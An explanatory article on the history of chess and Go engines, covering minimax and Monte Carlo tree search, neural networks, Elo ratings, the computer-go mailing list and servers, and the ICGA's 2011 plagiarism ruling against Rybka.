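# How small open communities of chess and Go programmers shaped game AI and its norms

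## Chess and Go engines and the people who wrote them

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves. Large companies built the two most famous ones, IBM's Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, but most of the others came from hobbyists, university researchers and a few firms that sold chess software. From the 1990s on, these programmers discussed ideas on public mailing lists, matched their engines against each other on public servers and often published their code. Later, volunteers lent their home computers to test changes and train neural networks. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of recent years, is a free program that came out of this work.

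### Search and evaluation

Most engines have two parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation estimates how good a position is without looking further. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described both in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer had played the game.

Shannon noted that a machine could, in principle, follow every line of play to the end and work backwards to the best move. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The search therefore has to stop early, and the engine needs a way to judge the positions where it stops.

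Shannon's rough formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king was worth 200 points, more than everything else together, so no other gain could make up for losing it.

The search then assumes that each side plays its best move. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Programmers call this minimax search. Alpha-beta pruning, a later shortcut, gives the same answer with less work. After finding that the first move guarantees +1, the search can drop the second move as soon as it finds one reply that leaves White with less than +1, because Black's other replies cannot raise that move's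 score. The engine uses the time saved to look further ahead.

Piece counts are misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the count shows White a queen ahead for one move. Shannon proposed evaluating only quiet positions, and following captures and other forcing moves until they run out.

As computers got faster, chess engines using this approach surpassed the best human players. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov examined about two a second, according to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001). Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had made for chess. Stockfish now examines more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest general-purpose hardware, according to the Stockfish team.

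### Why Go was harder

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Chess-style search and evaluation failed in Go for more than three decades, partly because Go has many more possible moves. A player has about 200 each turn, compared with 37 in chess, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012). Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering about 1.9 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

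The main obstacle in Go was probably the lack of a good evaluation function rather than the size of the board. Before 2006, engines were weak even on the small 9 × 9 board, which has only 81 points. Counting material works well in chess, but in Go a lead in territory often goes with a worse strategic position, and a stone played in the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation functions were only about as accurate as a beginner's judgment. The mathematician I. J. Good noted the difficulty in 1965, and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes his remark that the principles of Go are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess."

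Handicap games show how far Go engines were behind strong human players. In these games the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins, normally nine at most. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher and strong amateur, gave 29 stones to Many Faces of Go, one of the best engines of the day, and still won (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, *Current Frontiers in Computer Go*, 2010). The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for an engine that could beat trainee professionals with no handicap. When the foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, engines had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more. The engines' methods gained almost nothing from faster computers.

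Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs began using in 2006, needs no handmade evaluation. The engine plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, where the rules determine the winner, and keeps a tree of the moves it has tried with their results. In each game, it first follows the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it plays semi-random moves for both sides until the game ends. It then adds the result to the record of every tree move it played, and adds one new position to the tree. A common formula for the score is W/n + C × √(ln N / n), where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is how many of those it won, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and C is a constant set by the programmer. The first term favours moves that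 have done well, and the second favours moves the engine has hardly tried. Suppose C is 1 and a position has had 110 simulations. A move with 60 wins in 100 tries scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and a move with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the engine tries the second move next. If that move keeps losing, its score drops and the engine returns to the first.

Semi-random games give a useful estimate of a position as long as both sides blunder about equally, because the mistakes then roughly cancel out over many games. For the same reason, improving the simulated moves can weaken an engine. The French programmers of MoGo found that this sometimes happened, so they kept a change only if the whole engine played better with it. The method was also unreliable in races between two groups of stones where only one can survive. Rimmel and colleagues explain that simulations might give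 each side about a 50% chance when a competent player could see that one group was already dead.

Even so, the gain was large. As Go players improve, their kyu numbers fall to 1 and then their dan numbers rise, with each rank worth one handicap stone. On KGS, a public Go server, the best engine of the older kind ranked 6 kyu. By the time Gelly and colleagues wrote, the Monte Carlo engine Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher and within the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Extra computing power now made engines stronger too. Simulations can run on many processors at once, though with some waste, because each one starts without the results of those still in progress.

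### Neural networks and self-play

Neural networks then gave engines a better way to judge positions than playing random games. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a game engine, its input is a board position, and its output might be the chance of winning or a probability for each legal move. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of example positions. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of network, one to suggest moves and one to estimate the winner. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time an engine had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

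The examples can come from human games or from self-play, in which an engine plays against itself. AlphaGo used both. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with only the rules and trained for 40 days on its own games. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, it then won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the top human player. DeepMind's AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

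Programmers also use self-play as a test, by matching a new version of an engine against the old one over thousands of games.

Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search but now relies on a neural network to evaluate positions. The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, since a slower evaluation would leave less time for search. The Stockfish team trained the current version's network on hundreds of billions of positions.

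### The Elo scale

Engine programmers report strength in Elo points, a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo worked out for human chess players. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. A score of 64% over 100 games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

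Differences between versions of strong engines are small. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. The Stockfish team also reports that the new version won four times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped, so that a lopsided opening favours neither engine. The two figures are consistent because most pairs are tied. If both come from the same match, and a won pair usually means one win and one draw, then Stockfish 18 won about 35% of the pairs, lost 9% and tied 56%.

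Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026 and gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18. Elo gains should add up, so it should lead Stockfish 17 by about 90 points and score about 63% against it. This is only a rough estimate, because the gap between two engines changes with thinking time, hardware and openings, which is presumably why the team writes "up to".

### Who wrote the engines

University researchers took part from early on. Robert Hyatt, a professor at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote Crafty, a descendant of the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1983 and 1986. He let other programmers read Crafty's source code but did not let them build rival engines from it. In Go, academics made the main breakthrough, Monte Carlo tree search. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, wrote the engine Crazy Stone and coined the method's name, according to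 the Chess Programming Wiki. A French research team wrote MoGo, and Fuego came from Canada.

Other authors wrote engines for pleasure, and many still do. Stockfish began in 2008, when the Italian programmer Marco Costalba built on an open source engine by the Norwegian Tord Romstad. Members of the TalkChess forum still announce their own engines in threads such as *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), and some of these are among the leading engines. PlentyChess's author introduced a new kind of network input that encodes which pieces are under threat, and says that Stockfish and several other top engines have since adopted it.

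In 1991 the German company ChessBase, which sold a database of chess games, asked the Dutch programmer Frans Morsch for an engine to go with it, and he wrote Fritz. After Morsch retired, ChessBase sold other programmers' engines under the Fritz name, including Vasik Rajlich's Rybka. ChessBase's *All new releases in May!* (2026) lists a new edition, Fritz 21.

Free, commercial and corporate projects shared some of the same programmers. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, wrote a free chess engine called Sjeng, then sold a closed version called Deep Sjeng, and started the volunteer project Leela Zero in 2017. Company laboratories also recruited chess and Go programmers. Deep Blue grew out of machines that graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University, and part of that team moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990. DeepMind hired computer Go researchers, including David Silver, who had worked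 on MoGo's methods.

An engine's licence determined what others could do with it. An open source licence lets anyone read, use, change and share a program's source code. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) that covers Stockfish, also requires anyone who distributes the program or a changed version of it to provide its source code and grant the same freedoms.

Free chess engines eventually overtook commercial ones. When Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, its main challenger in tournament finals was Leela Chess Zero, another open source engine, and the Stockfish team said top-level engine chess was "firmly in the hands of teams embracing free and open-source software". The team had an interest in saying so, but Stockfish has won every main event of the two leading engine championships since 2020.

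### Timeline

- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.
- 2006: Crazy Stone wins the 9 × 9 Go gold medal at the Computer Olympiad with Monte Carlo tree search.
- 2008: Stockfish has its first release, in November.
- 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in Seoul.
- 2017: DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero in October and AlphaZero in December.
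- 2017: Pascutto releases Leela Zero, an open source attempt to reproduce AlphaGo Zero.
- 2019: David Wu publishes KataGo, an open source Go engine that is much cheaper to train.
- 2026: Stockfish 18 comes out in January and Stockfish 19 in September.

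## How programmers shared ideas: mailing lists, forums and public servers

Go programmers discussed their work mainly on the computer-go email list. Its members included university researchers, hobbyists, developers of commercial engines and, by 2014, employees of Google DeepMind. They argued about methods, reported experiments and linked to new papers. On the public servers, anyone could quickly test a new idea against other people's programs.

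### Ranking the engines

Eric Pettersen, who wrote the engine gottaGo, maintained an early public ranking called the Computer Go Ladder. He said its main purpose was "having fun". *The Computer Go Ladder* lists 21 engines, including commercial, academic and free ones, and records how many handicap stones each could give the one below. Programmers who thought their engine had improved could challenge the engine below to show that theirs could give more stones, or the engine above to show that theirs needed fewer. A new engine started at the bottom and challenged each engine in turn until it lost, and handicap games then settled its exact place. Programmers played the challenges on the Internet Go Server, and results involving the top engines went out on the computer-go mailing list.

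For each challenge, two programmers had to arrange a game. The American programmer Don Dailey wrote the Computer Go Server (CGOS), which made this unnecessary. According to computer-go.info's *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots*, a programmer connected an engine, and the server picked its opponents, rated the results and stored the games for anyone to download. CGOS began with 9 × 9 games and later added the full board. Engines had to understand the Go Text Protocol (GTP), a shared set of commands for passing moves and clock times between programs. Members of the mailing list also discussed gaps in the protocol. Nick Wedd, who organised tournaments on the KGS server, noticed that an engine had no way to request the current position or its remaining time.

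Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so the CGOS scale needed a fixed point. GNU Go, a free engine under the GPL, served as that point, with its rating held at 1,800 whatever its results. In a later version of the server software, a new engine starts at the average rating of the active engines, and its rating then rises or falls with its results.

These ratings could mislead. The ratings of engines far above the fixed point ended up too close together. A recalculation from the game records put one strong engine at 3,670 when the standings page showed 3,102, and the operator fixed its rating at the higher figure. Elo also assumes that strength is a single quantity, which was not quite true of Go engines. In one set of matches, Many Faces of Go beat GNU Go 70% of the time and Crazy Stone beat GNU Go 55% of the time. From those results, the Elo formula predicts that Crazy Stone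 should win about a third of its games against Many Faces, but it won 90%, though over only 20 games.

Wedd's tournaments on KGS ran nearly every month from April 2005 to November 2017, and his website computer-go.info lists 132. The *Nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006) is typical. In the formal division, which had stricter entry conditions, eight engines played ten rounds on the 9 × 9 board with eight minutes a side. Each round paired engines with similar scores. MoGo and GNU Go each won eight games, and MoGo took first on a tie-break. Programmers supplied their own computers and internet connections, and Wedd wrote up each event, including the engines that disconnected and lost on time.

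Chess programmers met on Computer Chess Club, a moderated web forum that opened in 1997 and later moved to TalkChess. They relied on volunteer testers, such as the Swedish Chess Computer Association, who ran the engines on their own machines and published rating lists. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) held the world computer chess championship and the Computer Olympiad, where Go engines also competed. It also published a journal and ruled on plagiarism complaints. Research and competition were closely linked. The *Computer Games Workshop 2007* (2007) took place alongside that year's Olympiad and accepted 22 of 24 papers after what its organisers called a "light" refereeing process.

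Some people read discussions of both chess and Go programming. In February 2002 a member of Computer Chess Club asked how many Elo points would equal a gain of one handicap stone, the usual estimate of how much Go engines improved each year. Karjalainen (2002), in *Computer Go Resources*, answered by quoting a Go FAQ.

### What members posted and what they kept

A thread from October 2007 shows what the mailing list was like. *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (Shriver, 2007) linked to a magazine article by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers. Hsu planned to build special hardware for Go and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much on the full board. Another member pointed out that the list had discussed the article the week before, but members discussed it again.

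Much of the new discussion was about null-move pruning, a chess shortcut. The search lets one side pass, looks ahead less deeply than usual, and skips the rest of the branch if that side still stands well. Erik van der Werf, who wrote the Go engine Steenvreter, had tried it in an earlier program, where it made the search much smaller but the engine consistently weaker. Magnus Persson's engine Viking had searched deeper with it, but he never saw it play better. Rémi Coulom explained that the shallower search hides long-term threats, which Go evaluation functions cannot judge. Journals seldom print failures like these, so the list was probably the only place most programmers could learn of them.

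In the same thread a member wondered whether Microsoft's research on predicting professional moves could narrow an engine's search. Two days later Coulom replied that Crazy Stone already did something like this, and linked to his paper. People also asked about details that papers leave out. René, for instance, asked Coulom and another engine author how to keep track of a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, without slowing the program down too much.

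Members shared their code less freely than their ideas. Crazy Stone, MoGo and Zen were all closed source, though an executable version of MoGo was available to download, and one list member entered a cluster of MoGo copies on KGS. The main open source engines were GNU Go and, later, Fuego and Pachi.

### Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 to 2008

Playing random games to judge a Go position was an old idea by 2006. Bouzy and Helmstetter, in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, trace it to the physicist Bernd Brügmann, whose engine Gobble (1993) played many almost random games from the current position. Gobble gave each move the average score of the games in which it had been played. Its only Go knowledge was a rule against filling one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. The entry for Gobble in Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, reads "Not considered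 seriously". Gobble stood ninth of 16 on the ladder's 9 × 9 list. A group of researchers in Paris took up the idea between 2000 and 2005.

Coulom began Crazy Stone in July 2005. Earlier Monte Carlo engines looked a few moves ahead in the ordinary way, then separately played random games from the positions they reached. Coulom (2006) combined the two steps in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, so that the results of earlier games guided later ones.

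Coulom also had to decide how to score a position from the games that passed through it. If a move allows ten replies, nine harmless and one crushing, the average over all ten makes the move look good, although a competent opponent would choose the crushing reply. But after only a few games, the reply that looks strongest may just have been lucky, so it is also a mistake to score the move by that reply alone, as minimax does, too early. His formula starts with the average and moves gradually towards the minimax value as the number of games grows.

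Crazy Stone won the 9 × 9 division of the KGS tournament on 8 January 2006. On 25 January Coulom (2006), in *GNU Go blunders*, sent two games to GNU Go's mailing list, saying only that GNU Go had blundered in them and that its developers might like to take a look. In April one of those developers posted a patch that added a Monte Carlo evaluation to GNU Go, and warned that it was crude. Because GNU Go was open source, anyone could change the patch. On 26 April Baeckeroot (2006), in *MonteGNU*, reported that he had put his own simplified version on CGOS "for fun and curiosity". It played 3,500 random games for each promising move and judged the move by the share of games won instead of the average score.

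Baeckeroot was not sure that the change helped, but by September programmers knew that it did. Wedd wrote in his report on the *Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* that an engine did better by maximising its chance of winning rather than its margin. This made its play look odd, because an engine that was sure to win would give away points until it was barely ahead.

At the Computer Olympiad in Turin at the end of May, Crazy Stone scored 17 out of 20 and won the 9 × 9 gold medal. On the full board it scored 2 out of 10, according to *Crazy Stone*, the ICGA's record of its results.

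The other main contribution came from outside computer Go. In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published "Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning". Statisticians already had a good rule for how a gambler should divide coins between several slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it at every position in a search tree and called the method UCT. Its formula is given in the previous section. The search returns to the strongest reply more and more often, so that reply comes to dominate the average. UCT can therefore use plain averages and doesn't need Coulom's special formula.

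MoGo first appeared at the *Sixteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* on 2 July 2006, where Wedd welcomed it as the work of five French programmers. Crazy Stone won both divisions that day. MoGo's CGOS rating rose from 1,650 in July to 1,920 in early August, when it was the best engine on the server, according to Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) in *MoGo*. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, call it the first Go program to use UCT. If it already used UCT in August, its programmers had the idea before the paper came out.

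MoGo's developers also changed the random games. After each simulated move, the engine usually plays the next one right beside it if the local shape matches one of a set of handwritten patterns. Otherwise it picks a move at random. By 2010 every strong engine did something similar, according to Rimmel and colleagues.

Another addition was RAVE (rapid action value estimation). Ordinary tree search evaluates a move using only simulated games in which the player makes it immediately. RAVE also counts games in which the same player is the first to make that move later on, so one simulation gives information about dozens of moves. The estimate is rough, since a move can be good now and useless later, but it is available early, and Rimmel and colleagues report a big improvement. Gobble had counted moves in much the same way in 1993.

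MoGo won both divisions of the KGS tournaments in October and November 2006 and in January, February and March 2007. The March event used the full board. In February, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *I wasn’t sure it would ever happen* (2007), discussed the UCT paper. A reader replied that this was "a bit dated" and that MoGo was now the best such program. MoGo won the full-board event at the Olympiad that June, and Crazy Stone, which now used patterns from strong players' games, came second with 6 points out of 7.

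Professionals were still much stronger. In March 2008 Catalin Taranu, a 5 dan professional, gave MoGo nine stones and won. On 7 August, at the US Go Congress in Portland, MoGo played Myungwan Kim, an 8 dan professional, with the same handicap and won. This was the first time an engine had beaten a professional on the full board. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each. In September Kim gave it seven stones and won twice. In one of those games MoGo spent 35 moves chasing stones it could not catch.

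### The neural network papers of 2014

On 14 December 2014 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the engine Aya, posted a link to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey. They had trained a network to predict expert players' moves, then had it play whichever move it rated most likely, without any search. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the board, so what it learns about a shape in one corner also holds in the others. Yamashita reported that it won 91% of its games against GNU Go and 14% against Fuego, a much stronger engine that used Monte Carlo tree search.

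Several members of the list had also been planning to use convolutional networks for Go. Álvaro Begué had asked Yann LeCun, who pioneered these networks, about the idea a month earlier, and LeCun did not know of anyone trying it. Simberg had started a program but had only a slow computer and no suitable graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that makes training networks practical. Begué told the chess programmers on TalkChess that most of the list was excited and that Aja Huang had said he would soon publish even better results.

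Huang had written the engine Erica, which won the full-board event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. He now worked at DeepMind and would later join the AlphaGo team. On 19 December 2014 he announced *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang et al., 2014) on the mailing list and invited questions (Huang, 2014). The paper described a 12-layer network that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a 6 dan amateur. The network beat GNU Go in 97% of games without search.

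Van der Werf said the result was so impressive that it seemed "a bit suspicious" and asked for tests on newer professional games. Begué worked out from the paper's description that the network had 2,294,738 weights, and Huang confirmed the number. Hugh Perkins estimated that training it on rented GPUs would cost about $2,025, compared with $125 for Clark and Storkey's network. He wrote that this was too much for a weekend's fun but not for an organisation.

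In the most useful exchange, list members took four days to find and fix an error in the comparison between DeepMind's network and Clark and Storkey's. Yamashita thought the paper understated how many simulations Fuego had played in Clark and Storkey's tests, which would make the comparison unfair. Huang ran Fuego and got about 17,000 simulations in a ten-second move, while Yamashita averaged 33,000 on an ordinary desktop processor. The reason was that Huang had used a newer, stronger version of Fuego than Clark and Storkey had. He repeated the test with the older version and reported by 23 December that the DeepMind network won 56% of games at five seconds a move and 33% at ten. Clark and Storkey's had scored 12%.

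DeepMind kept much of its work private. Martin Müller asked for game records and hoped that someone would write an open source network to use with Fuego. David Silver replied that the company had approved releasing only the material in the paper and one game that Huang would post. Leela Zero and others eventually provided such a network.

In January 2015 Jonas Kahn asked on the mailing list whether anyone had trained a network to judge who was winning, using only the final result of each game. Darren Cook thought Monte Carlo search was better suited to scoring positions, and Stefan Kaitschick wrote that the main lesson of Monte Carlo search was "take your hands off that evaluation button." AlphaGo's second network did what Kahn had proposed. There is no sign that DeepMind took the idea from the list, and any group working on the problem might have thought of it.

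### Faster computers and academic papers

Open discussion had two rivals as an explanation for this progress: better hardware and ordinary academic publishing.

In *Crazy Stone:0003-11*, Coulom tested how thinking time affected his engine's results against GNU Go. A version of the engine played 100 games with about four minutes of thinking time each and won 25%. It won 32% with eight minutes and 36% with sixteen. Its Elo deficit shrank from about 190 points to about 100, or roughly 45 points for each doubling of time. With so few games, the true gain per doubling could easily be 20 or 70 points.

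MoGo gained 270 points on CGOS in about a month. Even if each doubling of computer speed added 70 points, faster hardware alone would have had to be about 15 times as fast to produce that gain, so most of it came from better methods unless MoGo was moved to a much larger machine. Games against professionals in 2008 also suggest that methods mattered more, though these were single games and prove little. According to computer-go.info, Crazy Stone ran on eight cores when it beat the 4 dan professional Kaori Aoba with an eight-stone handicap in September and a seven-stone handicap in December. MoGo had used 3,200 cores to win with nine stones, although against a higher-ranked player.

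Hardware still explains part of the delay between 1993 and 2006. By the mid-2000s, one processor could play 40,000 random 9 × 9 games a second. A 1993 computer was probably at least a hundred times slower, so Brügmann could not have run anything like Crazy Stone at full strength.

There is stronger evidence that ideas spread through published papers. UCT reached Go through a paper by researchers outside the list's usual circle, and another French researcher rebuilt Crazy Stone from Coulom's paper, copying its Go rules with the same values. After DeepMind published AlphaGo's design in January 2016, the commercial engine Zen improved very quickly. In March it beat the 9 dan professional Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap. Later that year it won one of three games without a handicap against Chikun Cho, also 9 dan, though it ran on a machine with 44 cores and four GPUs.

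Papers and the computer-go mailing list were hard to separate, because the same people wrote for both. Coulom's web page for the Crazy Stone paper refers readers to a message on the list about his later findings. A journal article by Rimmel and colleagues cites a list post by Zen's author about a failed experiment with "criticality", a measure of how strongly control of a point correlates with winning the game. The larger ideas came from the papers, while the list and the servers seem mainly to have made it faster to test, copy and correct them. It is difficult to say how much faster in 2006, because the public archive Hyperpape (2024) found in *Is the Computer Go Mailing List Available Anywhere?* goes back only to 2007.

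Programmers could share ideas without sharing code. Two closed source engines won most of the 30 regular monthly KGS tournaments from 2012 to 2014, Zen with 15 and Crazy Stone with seven. The open source engines Pachi and Fuego won three between them.

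## Who may reuse whose code: the Rybka case

Most of the strong Go engines were closed source, which left rivals little code to copy. In chess, by contrast, Robert Hyatt had published Crafty's source code, and in 2004 the French programmer Fabien Letouzey began releasing Fruit, which soon became one of the strongest engines in the world. Anyone could read the code of both engines, but chess programmers disagreed about how much they could take from it. The best-known dispute concerned Rybka, an engine by Vasik Rajlich that won the world computer chess championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In 2011 the ICGA ruled that Rajlich had plagiarised Crafty and Fruit, annulled the titles and banned him for life.

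### The rule on original work

The ICGA's Tournament Rule 2 required each engine to be the original work of the people entering it. A team whose code included or derived from other people's game-playing code had to name the other authors or the source on its entry form, though the rule did not define "derived". The tournament director could reject a close derivative, such as an engine that played nearly all the same moves as another, and could demand to see the source code.

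The ICGA had enforced the rule before. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, gives the ICGA's side, and its co-authors include the ICGA's president, David Levy. In 1989 the organisers expelled Quickstep, an unauthorised version of a commercial program. In 2003 they banned List from the tournament because its author refused to show his code. In Turin in 2006 they removed LION++ after four rounds, when two experts had separately inspected it and found it was not original. LION++'s programmers had credited Letouzey in the program but not on the application form, because they misread "application" in the rule as meaning the program. The ICGA let them enter a different engine later.

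Open source engines made the rule hard to apply, because reading their code was legal and widespread. Crafty's licence forbade entering it, or an engine derived from it, in a tournament. Fruit 2.1 came out in June 2005 under the GPL, which allows reuse on the conditions described earlier. Neither licence stopped programmers from learning from the code. Alpha-beta search and most other techniques were also common property. Letouzey said in 2008 that asking whether an engine was someone's "own work" made little sense to him.

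### From Fruit to the lifetime ban

Fruit came second in the 2005 world championship. That December Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 Beta, which won a tournament in Paderborn the same month. He told an interviewer that he had gone through Fruit's source code "forwards and backwards and took many things", and the file that came with Rybka included thanks to Fruit. Rybka was soon well ahead of every other engine. It shared second place in the 2006 championship and won the next four. Rajlich never named Fruit's author, Letouzey, on an entry form.

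In May 2007 someone using the name Jury Osipov released Strelka, an engine that gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions. He said he had based it on Fruit. When he published the source code of Strelka 2.0, Rajlich said it was obviously a clone of Rybka 1.0 Beta. Letouzey had also seen Strelka's code and considered it a complete rewrite of Fruit, "similar to a translation". He had left computer chess and did not learn until January 2011 that people connected Strelka with Rybka. If Letouzey and Rajlich were both right, Rybka was itself a rewrite of Fruit, as Letouzey hinted in an open letter.

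That argument has a gap. Letouzey noticed that many function names in Strelka were identical to Fruit's. Compiling source code into a program that a computer can run normally removes such names, so Osipov probably took them from Fruit's source code. He may have taken other parts of Strelka from there too.

On 1 March 2011 a group of programmers asked the ICGA to investigate. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Open letter to the ICGA about the Rybka-Fruit issue* lists 16 signatories, two more than the first version had. They included Letouzey, Tord Romstad of Stockfish, Don Dailey, who wrote the Go server CGOS, and the programmers of Shredder, HIARCS and Junior, Rybka's commercial rivals.

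The ICGA set up a panel of volunteers. Its secretaries, who ran it and wrote its report, were Hyatt, Mark Lefler and Harvey Williamson, a member of the HIARCS team. Sixteen of the 34 panel members voted, and all 16 found that Rybka had broken the rules. The ICGA's executive committee, which included Rémi Coulom, then voted 5–0 against Rajlich.

Doggers, *Rybka disqualified and banned from World Computer Chess Championships*, reproduces the full verdict of 28 June 2011, which annulled Rybka's results from 2006 to 2010 and required the return of the trophies and prize money. Zappa became the 2007 champion and HIARCS the 2008 champion. Junior, Shredder and Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Deep Sjeng shared the 2009 title, and Rondo and Thinker shared the 2010 title. Some committee members wanted to ban Rajlich for ten years, but the majority chose a lifetime ban.

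### The technical evidence

Rajlich had published Rybka only in compiled form, so the panel used disassembly, which turns a program into a readable list of machine instructions. Disassembly shows what the program calculates but cannot recover the original source code, because many different source texts could produce the same instructions. Rajlich could not supply the source either, and admitted that he had kept no record of versions before Rybka 4.

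Zach Wegner, one of the investigators, compared the evaluation functions of Rybka 1.0 Beta and Fruit 2.1. The main matches were:

| Part of the evaluation | What Wegner found |
|---|---|
| Piece-square tables | Same formulas for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and very similar ones for kings |
| King safety | Same method: count the pieces attacking squares near the king, add a value for each type of piece, then multiply by a weight that depends on the number of attacks |
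| Mobility | Same simple counts for knights, bishops, rooks and queens |
| Pawns | Same measures of isolated, doubled and open pawns, and very similar ones of backward, candidate and passed pawns |
| Rooks and queens | Same treatment of both pieces on the seventh rank, and of rooks on open files or near the enemy king's file |

Several of these features were already in Shannon's formula of 1950, and Letouzey said that almost every term in Fruit's evaluation had been described before. One shared feature therefore proves little. The case depends on how many features the engines shared, and on both engines calculating them in the same way. The panel also compared Rybka with other engines, and reported that Rybka's evaluation was 7.5 standard deviations away from theirs but nearly identical to Fruit's. That figure depends heavily on which features the investigators chose to count and how they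 scored partial matches. Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, listed ten substantive differences between Rybka's evaluation and Fruit's.

The most heated argument was about piece-square tables, which give each type of piece a bonus or penalty for each of the 64 squares. A knight, for example, scores more in the centre than in a corner. Riis pointed out that every number in Rybka's tables differs from Fruit's. The panel said that the formulas were the same. Both statements can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one engine scores a knight on the eight files by multiplying the pattern −3, −1, 1, 2, 2, 1, −1, −3 by 5, and another multiplies the same pattern by 8. The first gets −15, −5, 5, 10 and so on, and the second gets −24, −8, 8, 16 and so on, so every number differs even though the pattern is the same.

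The panel's report printed Fruit's code for these tables beside nearly identical code labelled "Rybka". In *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*, Riis (2012) called the "Rybka" column a fabrication, made by changing the weights in Fruit's code until it produced Rybka's numbers. One line multiplied a value by zero. Any compiler would have removed that step, so nobody could have recovered it from the compiled program. The report said the code was only a "functional equivalent", but Hyatt first presented the columns on the Rybka forum as a direct comparison, and three days later called the "Rybka" column "imaginary".

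Riis was right that the columns don't show how Rajlich's source code looked. Miguel Ballicora, who wrote the engine Gaviota, produced the same tables with code that looked quite different from Fruit's. Rajlich said he had generated his tables with a separate program in another programming language. He also thought the tables hardly mattered, since any reasonable choice changed an engine's strength by less than one Elo point. The panel did show that Fruit's patterns, with new weights, reproduce Rybka's tables. That suggests a common origin, though simple symmetrical patterns could also match by chance.

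The evidence about Crafty was stronger. In a version of Rybka that predated the first public release, the panel found hundreds of lines that appeared to be copied from Crafty. They included obsolete code and tests that no longer made sense, which Hyatt had left in Crafty by accident. Such leftovers are better evidence than useful features, because two programmers may both reward a rook on the seventh rank to win games, but they are very unlikely to write the same useless test. The panel also found a similar oddity in how Rybka and Fruit managed their time, which Riis attributed to one misplaced keystroke. However, the earliest championship in the ICGA's case was in 2006, after the release of Rybka 1.0 Beta, and the evidence about the versions that competed concerned Fruit.

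Rybka's strength and rapid improvement were weaker evidence, for or against copying, than either side thought. The panel was suspicious because Rybka's rating had risen from about 2064 to 2919 in little over a year, whereas engines past their first year usually gained at most 100 points annually. Riis replied that all new engines improved quickly after Fruit came out, and that Rajlich had been able to study earlier open versions of Fruit since 2004. He also argued that Rybka was so far ahead of Fruit that it must be substantially original. But in a ChessBase interview, *ICGA/Rybka controversy* (2012), Levy put the 32-bit version of Rybka 1.0 only 92 points above Fruit 2.1. An amateur had gained more, 135 points, by modifying Fruit to make Toga II, an acknowledged derivative.

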